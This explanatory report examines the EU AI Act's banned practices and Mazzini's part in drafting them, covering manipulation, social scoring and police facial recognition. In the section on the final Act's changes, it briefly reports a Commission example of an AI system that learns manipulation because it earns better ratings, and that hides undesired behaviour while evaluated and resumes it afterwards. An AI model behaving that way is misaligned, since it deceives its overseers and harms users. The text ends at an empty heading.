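# Gabriele Mazzini on the EU AI Act's prohibited practices and remote biometric identification

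## Who Mazzini is and what it means for the AI Act to ban a practice

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it sets conditions for selling and using AI systems, but Article 5 forbids some uses. These include social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment) and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer who was an official of the European Commission, the EU's executive, for seven years, led the drafting of the original proposal for the Act. He has since criticised the law, including some of its bans.

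### Mazzini's part in the law

Mazzini joined the Commission in August 2017 because he wanted to work where technology, policy and law meet. In 2018 he wrote a long paper on AI and EU law. He was not yet in the department that would lead on the Act. His unit was examining whether AI required changes to the EU's liability rules, he recalled in an interview with the events company Aurora Live, *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024). In another interview, EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*, he said he "essentially grew into the role" because he had already studied the subject when politicians began to ask for a law on AI.

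The political decision came in 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in her programme as Commission President. Mazzini then co-wrote the White Paper on AI of February 2020, which the Commission used to consult on ideas for a law. The Commission published the draft law, the 2021 proposal, on 21 April of that year. Mazzini led the AI Act team in the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, and left the Commission in July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force. According to the notes to a podcast episode, SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024), he quit because he worried about how the law would work in practice and about European competitiveness. He then became a research affiliate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab and a fellow of MIT Connection Science.

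Interviewers usually introduce Mazzini as the "architect and lead author" of the AI Act. In *EU AI Act*, his slides for a talk in Zurich, Mazzini (2025) more precisely calls himself architect and lead author of the AI Act *proposal*. The European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a profile from his time as an official, says more modestly that he "designed and co-drafted" it.

The narrower wording is better because an official who drafts a proposal does not decide what goes into it. The commissioners adopt the text together. The text also went through many drafts. When the proposal came out, GRC World Forums noted that the Commission had dropped an earlier clause with a general ban on "indiscriminate surveillance". Mazzini has made no known statement about who removed that clause or whether he agreed. It seems fair to credit him with the design of the proposal, but much less safe to treat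 each of its bans as his personal choice. Crediting him with the bans in the final Act is less safe still, since half of the original eight were not in the proposal.

### How the proposal became law

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council decide whether to pass them. Voters elect the members of Parliament, while the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each works out its own amendments, and both must then approve an identical text. They negotiate that text with the Commission in informal meetings called "trilogues". Mazzini and Bagni (2023), in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, stress that the Commission has no decision-making role in these meetings and is there to give technical support. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

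For the AI Act, Mazzini's slides give these dates:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council settles its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament settles its position.
- July to December 2023: the three institutions hold four trilogue meetings, and announce a deal on 8 December.
- 12 July 2024: the Act appears in the EU's Official Journal.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

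In Mazzini's summary, the two lawmaking bodies disagreed about how broad the Act should be, including the bans in Article 5. The Council wanted a narrower law and gave weight to national security and law enforcement. Parliament wanted a broader law with more protection of rights and stricter rules for the police and security services. Mazzini and his colleagues could explain their draft and advise on changes, but they had no vote on the final text.

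### The risk-based approach

The Act fits its rules to the risk of a use, a method known as the risk-based approach. Aurora Live asked Mazzini where it came from. He answered that it had been clear to him from the start that regulating AI as a technology made no sense, and that regulating every application of it made no sense either. Even among the applications that did deserve rules, he saw no reason to give all of them the same ones. So the drafters looked at the use case and built what he calls a pyramid. It has three levels with binding rules and a fourth without:

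- **Banned practices.** The Act's term is "unacceptable risk". Mazzini's slides give social scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. The latter, RBI for short, means finding out who people are at a distance by comparing their faces, gait or voices with a database.
- **High-risk systems.** Software for recruitment and medical devices belong here. Companies may sell and use them if the systems meet set requirements and pass a check beforehand.
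- **Systems with a transparency risk.** These include chatbots that people may take for a human being, and deepfakes. They are lawful as long as people learn that AI is involved.
- **Everything else.** There are no binding rules, though companies may follow voluntary codes.

The levels can overlap. A high-risk system that talks to people, for instance, may also have to make clear that it is a machine.

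Mazzini treats the pyramid as a choice. He told Aurora Live that it was not "carved in stone", and that the levels have no "ontological value" and could have been drawn differently, though he did not say how. If the levels are a policy choice, then so is moving a use from "high-risk" to "banned", and somebody has to give reasons for it. Mazzini and Bagni write that the Commission set out to regulate an application only where the risk makes this strictly necessary, and then with the smallest burden that is sufficient.

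The bans were a small part of the design. In his slides, Mazzini describes the 2021 proposal as "99% product legislation", meaning that it followed the pattern of EU safety law for products such as medical devices. The proposal also added some rules on banned practices and transparency, which he calls simple except for those on remote biometric identification.

### What a ban does that a high-risk label does not

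The Act treats software for evaluating staff, for example, as high-risk. A company that sells it must use suitable data, keep technical documentation and records, inform its customers, make human oversight possible, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Before the system reaches the market, it goes through a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements, and receives the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods. After that, national authorities can investigate and order corrections. This procedure is based on the premise that the risk is manageable and that a company which meets the requirements may sell its product.

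Now suppose the company adds a feature that infers employees' emotions from their faces. Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work, so the company cannot make the feature lawful by following the procedure, whether with better data, a human reviewer or a lower error rate. It must drop the feature or show that the ban does not cover it, for example because it falls under the exception for health and safety. The ban applies only in workplaces and schools, so the same software can be lawful elsewhere, though *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law, lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses.

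With a ban, then, nearly everything turns on the definition. A company with a high-risk system can argue about whether it has done enough. A company near one of the bans has to argue about what the words mean, and the words have turned out to need a good deal of explaining: the Commission's guidelines on the banned practices, as Mazzini's slides point out, run to 135 pages. (Live facial recognition by the police does not fit this picture neatly. The police may use it for certain purposes and under conditions, so safeguards do play a part there.)

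The bans were also among the first parts of the Act to take effect, on 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were to follow in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly give Brussels more time. For now, the delay also makes the legal difference between a banned use and one that narrowly avoids a ban greater than the drafters planned. The first is illegal, while the second does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, although other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

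The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum for failing to label AI-generated content at €15 million or 3%. When Aurora Live cited the €35 million and 7% figures and asked Mazzini what businesses should do, he advised them to engage critically with the rules, especially where these leave room for judgement, and to suggest sensible readings to the regulators. He was speaking of the Act in general, but there is almost no other advice for a company that wants to keep a product that may be banned.

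### The bans of 2021 and the bans of the final Act

The table gives each ban in brief, without its conditions and exceptions.

| Practice | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques that cause harm | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Those due to age or disability | Those due to age, disability or social or economic situation |
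| Social scoring | By or for public authorities | By anyone |
| Real-time RBI in public places | By the police, with exceptions | By the police, with exceptions |
| Predicting crime | No ban | Predicting from profiling alone that a person will offend |
| Facial recognition databases | No ban | Building them by untargeted scraping of images |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | At work and in education |
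| Biometric categorisation | No ban | To infer traits such as race or political opinion |

Counts of the bans vary. The Dutch organisation ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* found three in the 2021 proposal because it treated manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as one. The Commission now counts nine in the law. The Digital Omnibus added the ninth, which covers AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026, more than two years after Mazzini left the Commission.

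### Where Mazzini has explained himself

Mazzini's published views fall into two periods, and the date of a statement affects how much weight it can bear.

As an official, Mazzini wrote mainly as a lawyer explaining a text. He published "The Proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act: Considerations around Some Key Concepts" with Scalzo. In a November 2023 paper on banks and credit scoring, Mazzini and Bagni refer readers to it for the link between the Act and EU product law. The 2023 paper came out in the middle of the trilogues and carries a note that its views do not represent the Commission's position. He also appeared on the AI Ireland podcast as the Commission's team leader for the Act. Sampsa Samila of the IESE business school conducted the last interview of this period on 21 June and 1 July 2024 and published it that August in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. In it, Mazzini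 gives examples of what the bans on manipulation and social scoring are for. He still refers to the Commission as "we", but he is already fairly frank and doubts, for instance, that the Act strikes the right balance for small companies.

The remaining interviews date from after his departure:

- Aurora Live published its interview on 26 November 2024. It is the fullest source for his thinking on the risk levels.
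- SHIFT recorded its episode at the TEDAI conference in Vienna in 2024. A second podcast interview from TEDAI Vienna, Trending Topics' *AI Act Architect*, has a title that quotes him as saying the existing rules are "way more than enough".
- A venture capital firm, Brighteye, published a two-part conversation in March and April 2025. Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, wrote it up in the first person, "in Gabriele's words", so the opinions are Mazzini's but the phrasing may not always be. It contains his objections to two of the bans that were not in the proposal.
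- The Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* interviewed him on 12 September 2025. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post hostile to the Act, quotes parts of it in English.

In November 2024, Mazzini hoped that other countries would adopt the risk-based approach, but by September 2025 he told the Swiss paper that he doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all.

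That shift is a reason to be careful with what he now says about 2021. A page of the Zurich slides headed "My original objectives & ideas" includes acting on proper evidence and keeping to a limited set of uses, under the motto "less is more". He may well have thought this at the time, and a proposal with four bans is consistent with it. But he wrote the page in August 2025, when he was already unhappy with the longer list. The wording of the proposal and the Commission's attached memorandum are firmer evidence of what the first four bans meant in 2021, though they record the Commission's reasons, which may not have been Mazzini's own.

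## Manipulation and social scoring

Three of the four bans in the 2021 proposal dealt with manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and social scoring. All three were narrower than the Commission's public descriptions suggested, and Parliament and the Council later widened each one.

### The bans as proposed in 2021

The first prohibition in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* covered AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". It would have banned selling or using such a system to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else.

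The proposal did not define "subliminal". Typical examples are an image that flashes in a video too briefly for the viewer to notice, or a spoken message hidden under other sounds. These techniques are few, and EU media law already prohibited them in audiovisual advertising. The harm condition narrowed the ban further. If a game flashed hidden images at its players to make them spend their savings, the ban would not have applied unless the players also suffered psychologically, because financial loss alone did not count.

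The second ban covered systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or to physical or mental disability, whether or not they used a hidden technique. The same conditions about purpose and harm applied. The ban protected children, for example, but not adults whose only vulnerability was heavy debt.

The social scoring ban had four conditions:

- A public authority uses the system, or somebody does so on its behalf.
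- The system evaluates or classifies people's trustworthiness over a certain period of time.
- It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of known or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
- The score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a municipality that scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from people with low scores. The things it counts against them include late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering. The 2021 wording would also have covered this, but not a chain of shops that treated its customers the same way, because the chain is not a public authority.

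Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, described the ban in broader terms when she presented the proposal in April 2021. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021), she said it would cover any type of scoring system that ranks people by their social behaviour. Her example of manipulation was a toy that uses voice assistance to get a child to do something dangerous.

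### Objections to the 2021 wording

Lawyers soon noticed the gap for private companies. According to Ruzzi's *Report on the Conference "AI Regulation in the EU"*, Giorgio Resta, a law professor at Roma Tre University, argued on 31 May 2021 that the proposal overestimated the impact of some AI systems when public authorities used them and overlooked the risks of the same systems when companies did. He cited the sharing economy, which relies heavily on personal scores. At the same event, Nicolas Petit, a professor of competition law, found the harm condition inconsistent because Article 5 mentioned only physical and psychological harm, while a recital referred to "material or immaterial" harm.

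Brando Benifei, one of the members of Parliament in charge of the Act, was more worried about evasion. *The Age of AI Regulation* (Barros Vale, Demetzou and Matheson, 2022) summarises a November 2021 debate in which he said that scorers could get round the ban by ranking citizens in some other way or sorting them into "good" and "bad". He also warned that scoring by public bodies and companies might come to look legitimate if Article 5 did not list it.

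Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, was on the same panel and defended the list as comprehensive and precise enough. She said the second ban covered only vulnerabilities due to age and disability because companies would find it difficult to identify other kinds when developing or using a system. She saw no need to cover economic harm, since the proposal built on laws that already protected consumers or soon would: the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act. Benifei replied that such laws protect people only if they are enforced.

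Sioli gave these reasons. Mazzini worked in the same department, but he has made no known statement about why the proposal left out private scorers or financial harm. Sioli's reasons also explain less about social scoring than about manipulation, because she addressed private scorers only with a general assurance that the list was sufficient.

She had a point about economic harm. Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so it can deal with smaller losses than Article 5 now can. But it protects only consumers, and only against traders, while Article 5 protects anyone. Because Article 5 forbids both the sale and the use of a system, an authority can also step in before the system has hurt people.

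### What the final Act changed

The final Act met most of these objections, although it also made the first ban harder to apply in some respects.

The manipulation ban now covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud somebody. The 2021 wording would probably have missed this case, because the victim consciously hears the voice and the harm is financial. The final ban includes financial and economic harm, which addresses Petit's point. But it also requires the harm to be "significant", which the proposed ban did not, and the technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban therefore no longer covers a subliminal technique that causes only mild psychological harm, as the 2021 wording did.

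In a less visible change, the final Act bans manipulation with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, whereas the proposal banned systems that manipulate people "in order to" distort it. The European Commission concludes that the manipulation need not be intentional. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation leads the people who train it to give it better ratings. The Commission also mentions a system that detects when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The ban may apply to such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely. It will usually not apply to a chatbot that merely gets facts wrong, provided the company has warned users and built in safeguards.

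The second ban now also protects people in "a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission says this includes extreme poverty and, in some cases, temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. It excludes loneliness, reasoning that anyone can be lonely, though a companion app that makes lonely users dependent on it may still break the first ban. An advertiser may not use AI to aim predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes, but the ban does not cover targeting people by their phone model. A company could easily get these distinctions wrong, so Sioli's worry about identifying vulnerabilities was reasonable, even if the lawmakers decided to accept the difficulty.

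The ban on social scoring is no longer limited to public authorities. The Council removed that limit in its position of December 2022. In February 2023, as the European Business Review reported, Benifei and his co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache made the same change in their draft amendments, ahead of Parliament's vote that June.

The lawmakers also dropped the word "trustworthiness". The final ban refers to evaluating or classifying people, and the European Commission accepts that a score may be a number, a ranking or a label. This addresses much of Benifei's worry about evasion, since calling the score something else, or sorting people into "good" and "bad", no longer avoids the ban. Adding a human reviewer does not avoid it either, as long as the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role.

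### Mazzini's toy

The text was final by the time Mazzini spoke to Samila in June and July 2024. He explained the bans with two examples and gave no definitions. The first was "a voice-activated toy that encourages bad behavior in children", which he called cognitive behavioural manipulation. It was probably a stock example at the Commission, since Vestager had used nearly the same one in 2021. The only difference is that her toy led the child into danger.

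The European Commission describes a similar toy in its guidelines. It sets children increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and gives them digital rewards and praise in return. The Commission puts this toy under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, because the toy abuses children's natural curiosity and desire for rewards. That ban was already the better fit in 2021. Vestager linked the toy to subliminal techniques, but a voice that a child can hear is not subliminal. The subliminal ban would fit only if the toy used, say, sounds too faint to notice.

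Now suppose the toy openly announces that it is trying to talk the child into climbing the bookcase. Under the subliminal ban of 2021, this would have been a complete defence. Under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities it makes no difference, then or now, because that ban has no condition about what the victim knows. (Even the wider manipulation ban of the final Act can apply to people who notice a technique but are unable to resist it.)

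For adults, openness matters much more. The European Commission would allow a language course that uses subliminal techniques, for example, if the learners know about them and freely agree. It does not extend this reasoning to children. The Commission explains that the second ban omits the condition about informed decisions because the vulnerability of children and other protected groups already reduces their capacity to make such decisions.

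However, the toy may fall outside the ban, which requires significant harm. A toy that teaches a child to swear encourages bad behaviour, as Mazzini put it, but hardly causes significant harm. Bruises are normally not enough either, although the European Commission advises more caution with children. Taken literally, Mazzini's example is therefore wider than the ban, and Vestager's version is more accurate. But he was giving a quick illustration in an interview, and it would be unfair to read it as a legal opinion.

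A toy's software might learn by itself that giving children dares keeps them playing. Under the 2021 proposal, the manufacturer could have argued that it had not built the toy to distort anyone's behaviour. Under the final Act, the toy's effect on behaviour is enough for the ban to apply, at least if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the danger and did too little about it.

### Credit scoring and "trustworthiness"

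Mazzini's second example was social scoring that categorises people "not on established practices like credit scoring, but on their 'trustworthiness'". The word "trustworthiness" comes from the 2021 proposal and was no longer in Article 5 when he used it, so he was in effect explaining the ban as his team had drafted it. Under the final Act, credit scoring has to be distinguished from social scoring on some other basis.

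A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Mazzini and Bagni describe one common method, the decision tree. The software divides past customers into groups with similar characteristics and calculates how often each group defaulted. It then assigns a new applicant the default rate of the matching group. Mazzini and Bagni say the Commission classed credit scoring systems as high-risk because the scores determine access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and because they can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. They add that machine learning lets lenders gather and use much more information. This makes credit scoring harder to distinguish from social scoring, since the extra information may have little to do with a person's finances.

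A credit score fits the opening words of the ban. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the scores of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, were a form of profiling. The European Commission accepts that such profiling may be an evaluation of people under Article 5. Whether the score is lawful then depends on the data used and on what happens to the person as a result.

A lender that looks at an applicant's income, expenses and debts and charges a higher rate of interest is doing ordinary credit scoring, which is high-risk but allowed if the lender also respects consumer credit law. Another lender might also consider personal characteristics that have nothing to do with the loan, and refuse a mortgage because of them. The European Commission gives almost exactly this case as an example of banned social scoring, although both lenders would call the result a credit score. The Consumer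 Credit Directive helps to separate the two cases by specifying which data are relevant and excluding information from social networks. Established practices tend to have rules like these, so Mazzini's "established" is a decent rule of thumb. But a new credit agency that sticks to financial data can also comply, and being established doesn't protect an agency that starts to use unrelated data.

Insurance is more difficult. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a car insurer may charge more when a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, provided that the increase is proportionate. A life insurer may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to set its premiums. Such data might nonetheless predict how long people live. The Commission's test is whether the data have an apparent connection with the purpose of the score, and a statistician and a customer may well disagree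 about that. The company has to show the authorities that the data are relevant. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

The European Commission regards the star ratings in Resta's sharing economy, such as those passengers give drivers or guests give hosts, as a mere aggregation of human opinions. They fall outside the ban unless the platform combines them with other information and uses an AI system to evaluate people on that basis.

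Platforms also score their workers. In *The Prohibition of Artificial Intelligence Systems That Evaluate and Classify People*, Presno Linera recalls that the Spanish delivery company Glovo graded its couriers as beginner, junior or senior. Customers' ratings and the courier's efficiency counted towards the score, and the company could demote anyone who had accepted no work for three months. Because all of this information comes from the job itself, the ban would probably apply only if a court found the treatment unjustified or disproportionate. Resta got the wording he wanted, but it may change little for the companies he had in mind.

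Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, takes this doubt further. He observes that the ban is explicitly inspired by China's plan to rate every citizen, and that the Act is not meant to prohibit Europe's own scoring of borrowers, employees and benefit claimants. He seems right about most commercial scoring. But the European Commission interprets the ban more strictly for public authorities than he suggests, and several of its examples resemble things that European governments have done. In one, a tax office flags parents for possible childcare benefit fraud partly on the basis of low income and dual nationality, much as the Dutch authorities did. In another, a labour agency scores unemployed people partly on their marital status and chronic illnesses. Poland ran a similar system and abandoned it as unconstitutional years before the ban took effect.

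## Live facial recognition by the police and its exceptions

The last of the four bans in the 2021 proposal was on police use of real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places. It covered only the use of these systems, so companies could still sell them. It was the only one of the four with a list of exceptions, and Parliament and the Council were still arguing about it in the final talks of December 2023.

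### What the 2021 ban covered

*Between Prohibited Risks and High Risks*, a paper on facial recognition under the Act, distinguishes identification from verification, which checks whether people are who they claim to be, and from categorisation, which sorts them into groups. The ban does not apply to an airport gate that compares a traveller with her passport photo, because this is verification.

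The 2021 draft of the Act called a system "remote" if it worked at a distance and its operator did not know beforehand whether a given person would be there. The final Act refers instead to identifying people without their "active involvement", typically at a distance. This covers a camera above a square but not a fingerprint scanner at a police station.

Identification is "real-time" if filming, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. Identification after a short delay still counts as real-time, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment before they run the search. Neither text defines a significant delay in minutes.

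A publicly accessible space is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide by a network of digital rights groups, lists shopping centres, libraries and sports venues as examples, even where visitors have to pay. "Law enforcement" covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime and protecting public security. A private security company falls under the ban only when it does this work for the state.

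These definitions left a good deal out. Five days after the Commission published the proposal, a research chair at the University of Grenoble Alpes and Microsoft held a workshop on it. According to the chair's report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the participants agreed that the ban did not cover:

- **Private users.** A supermarket could scan shoppers to reduce theft, and a stadium could look for fans it had excluded.
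- **Public authorities with other purposes.** A town council could use live facial recognition to speed up entry to a venue.
- **Post RBI.** The police could identify a suspect later from a photo or a video still.
- **Closed spaces.** The police could use live identification in places that the public cannot enter.

Other rules still applied to all four. The proposal classed every RBI system as high-risk and required an outside body to assess it, unless the manufacturer fully followed harmonised European standards. Data protection law could also forbid a use that Article 5 allowed. In February 2020 a French court rejected facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, because the pupils' consent was not valid and less intrusive checks were available.

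### The exceptions of 2021

Under the proposal, the police could use live identification where this was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrator or suspect of one of 32 kinds of offence, if national law punished it with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

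The 32 offences come from the law on the European Arrest Warrant and range from terrorism to product piracy, so the third exception was much wider than the other two.

A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use beforehand. In urgent cases, the police could start without approval and request it during or after use. The ban applied in full in any member state that had not passed its own detailed rules allowing exceptions. A state could adopt all three exceptions, some of them or none.

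An earlier draft, which leaked to *Politico* on 13 April 2021, required more procedural steps. The authority would have had to publish a summary of the planned use for public comment for at least 15 working days, and two European boards would have monitored whether decisions were consistent. Workshop participants said these steps were considered too burdensome and complicated. A three-week wait would have been useless in the search for a missing child, but without the boards there was less to stop one country from approving what another refused.

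### The case for a ban with exceptions

A brief search found no statement by Mazzini on why the proposal banned live identification but allowed exceptions. Anyone looking further might start with the paper he wrote with Scalzo on the proposal's key concepts. The best available account of the reasoning comes from the Grenoble workshop. Officials from three Commission departments attended, including Mazzini's, but he is not on the list of participants. The discussion was held under a rule of anonymity, so readers cannot tell which reasons came from the Commission's officials.

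One reason was that the member states are largely responsible for policing. They have given the EU powers over data protection and fundamental rights, but have kept national security, identity checks and most of the fight against crime. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had also told the Commission that public security could justify facial recognition in public spaces under strict conditions. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* infers that the Commission therefore tried to "nationalise" the debate by making a ban the EU default and letting each country decide whether to depart from it.

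This explains the politics better than the law. The Commission based these rules on the EU's power over data protection. If that power was enough to ban live identification at a protest, it is hard to see why it was not enough for a ban without exceptions, which Parliament later voted for.

The participants also pointed out that the law already restricted the police before the Act. The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice, allows them to process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary, with safeguards and a basis in law. The ban was therefore less new than it seemed. A supporter of a complete ban could reply that the strict necessity test had not settled much, because governments still disagreed about what it permitted.

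The directive did not require anyone outside the police to approve each use of live identification. The proposal added that requirement, and this is the strongest part of the case. Police officers have an obvious interest in finding their own search necessary, while a judge can refuse to authorise it.

The public was also divided. In the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper, 28% of respondents wanted a general ban on RBI in public spaces, and 29.2% wanted a specific EU guideline or law before anyone could use it there. Another 15% would have allowed it only in certain cases and under conditions, 4.5% asked for further requirements, and only 6.2% thought no new rules were needed. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures are weak evidence of what Europeans in general thought, but they show that the Commission had support for acting and no majority for a complete ban.

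### The dispute, 2021 to 2023

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. Their best argument was that a camera can find one suspect in a crowd only by scanning everybody in it, including the people the police are not looking for. A city that wants to be ready for an emergency also has to install the system beforehand, so even a narrow exception can require a large surveillance network.

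In Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*, Lareo, a computer engineer speaking for this side, added that possible benefits do not make a technology necessary. He compared the technology with research on human embryos, which some people consider undesirable whatever it might achieve, and said that European police already do fairly well without the technology.

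On 6 October 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248. It called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. It also called for a moratorium on facial recognition used to identify people, except to identify victims of crime. The resolution was not binding, but it showed the position Parliament was moving towards.

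The Council, by contrast, moved to loosen the restrictions. Slovenia, which chaired it in late 2021, circulated wording that would let private companies carry out live identification for the police and would widen the permitted uses. The monitoring group Statewatch noticed the changes, and Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU* reported them. The Council's position of December 2022 dropped the word "imminent" from the exception for threats and added threats to health and critical infrastructure. It also let the police search for suspects in other offences punishable under national law by at least five years in prison. EDRi said that this watered down the ban, and recorded dissent from Germany and, reportedly, Austria.

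Some governments had a more basic objection and wanted a separate law on police use of AI, according to *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, which compares the three institutions' positions. Gikay, a lecturer in law at Brunel University, argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*. The hardest case for supporters of a complete ban is a kidnapped child. Police officers are already allowed to watch a station's cameras for her face, so there must be a strong reason to forbid them software that could find her in time.

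Parliament's committees voted in May 2023 to ban the use of live identification in publicly accessible spaces by anyone, without exceptions, and the full Parliament adopted this position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28. The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore some exceptions but failed. Parliament also wanted to ban post RBI on footage of public places, unless a court had approved it beforehand and the police needed it for a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

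Parliament was right to extend the rules to recorded footage if its concern was surveillance. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe called the line between live and later identification "arbitrary" in a briefing covered by Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. The police could stockpile images of faces and identify the people in them later. EDRi considers later identification potentially more harmful, according to Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*. This view has some merit, because an archive can show where people have been for months, not just where they are now.

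### The deal of December 2023

Parliament gave up its complete ban in the deal announced on 8 December 2023. In the final Act, the police may use live identification in publicly accessible spaces only where this is strictly necessary for:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
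- locating or identifying a person suspected of one of 16 kinds of offence, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence, if national law punishes the offence with a maximum of at least four years.

The 16 offences include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and organised or armed robbery. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls all three exceptions narrow. That description fits the exception for suspects, since the final list of offences is half as long as the one in the proposal. But the exception for missing people now covers adults who are not thought to be victims of crime, and a terrorist threat need only be "foreseeable", which is a broader condition than imminent.

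The safeguards are also more detailed than in 2021. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and must limit the time, place and people the search covers. They have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it later. A court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding has to authorise each use.

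In a justified emergency, the police may start using the system without authorisation, but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone. They must notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

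Member states still choose whether to allow any of these police uses, and they may pass stricter laws. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* advises campaigners to press for a full national ban, which could extend to private companies. Legal experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* complained in February 2024 that the law contained only "an in-principle prohibition" with complex conditions and exceptions.

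### Three cases

The table compares three cases under the proposal, Parliament's position of June 2023 and the final Act.

| Case | 2021 proposal | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police search a station live for a missing child | Allowed with authorisation, if national law provides for it | Banned | Allowed with authorisation, if national law provides for it |
| Police identify a burglar from stored video | Not banned; high-risk | Banned for an ordinary burglary | Not banned; high-risk, with some limits on use |
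| A shop scans its customers live | Not banned; high-risk | Banned | Not banned; high-risk |

Parliament's text would have restricted the search for the child in the station more than many of its supporters may have realised. If the police had given up on live search and run the child's photo against the previous hour's recordings, that would have been post RBI, which Parliament allowed only in connection with certain serious crimes. If the child had simply wandered off, the police would have had to look through the recordings by eye.

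French police used facial recognition to identify a man from images after a burglary in Lyon in 2019. He challenged the system in court without success. The prosecutor argued that facial recognition had been only one of several investigative tools. Under Parliament's text, the search would have been illegal unless organised crime was involved, because burglary is not among the serious crimes the text referred to.

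Under the final Act, the police need authorisation within 48 hours when they use post RBI to search for a suspect or convicted person. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, as in the Lyon case. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. These limits are part of the high-risk rules, so they too have been postponed to December 2027.

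Whether the shop may use facial recognition depends almost entirely on the GDPR, which generally forbids processing biometric data to identify people but has exceptions. Customers do not consent merely by walking in. The absence of a ban in Article 5 therefore does not give the shop permission.

### What Mazzini has said of the compromise

The same brief search found no statement by Mazzini on the compromise. In his brief remarks on RBI in the Zurich slides, he does not indicate whether he thinks the exceptions are too wide, too narrow or about right. His later criticism of other bans is not evidence of his view either, because those bans were added after the original proposal, which already included the ban on live identification.

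### Italy's decree

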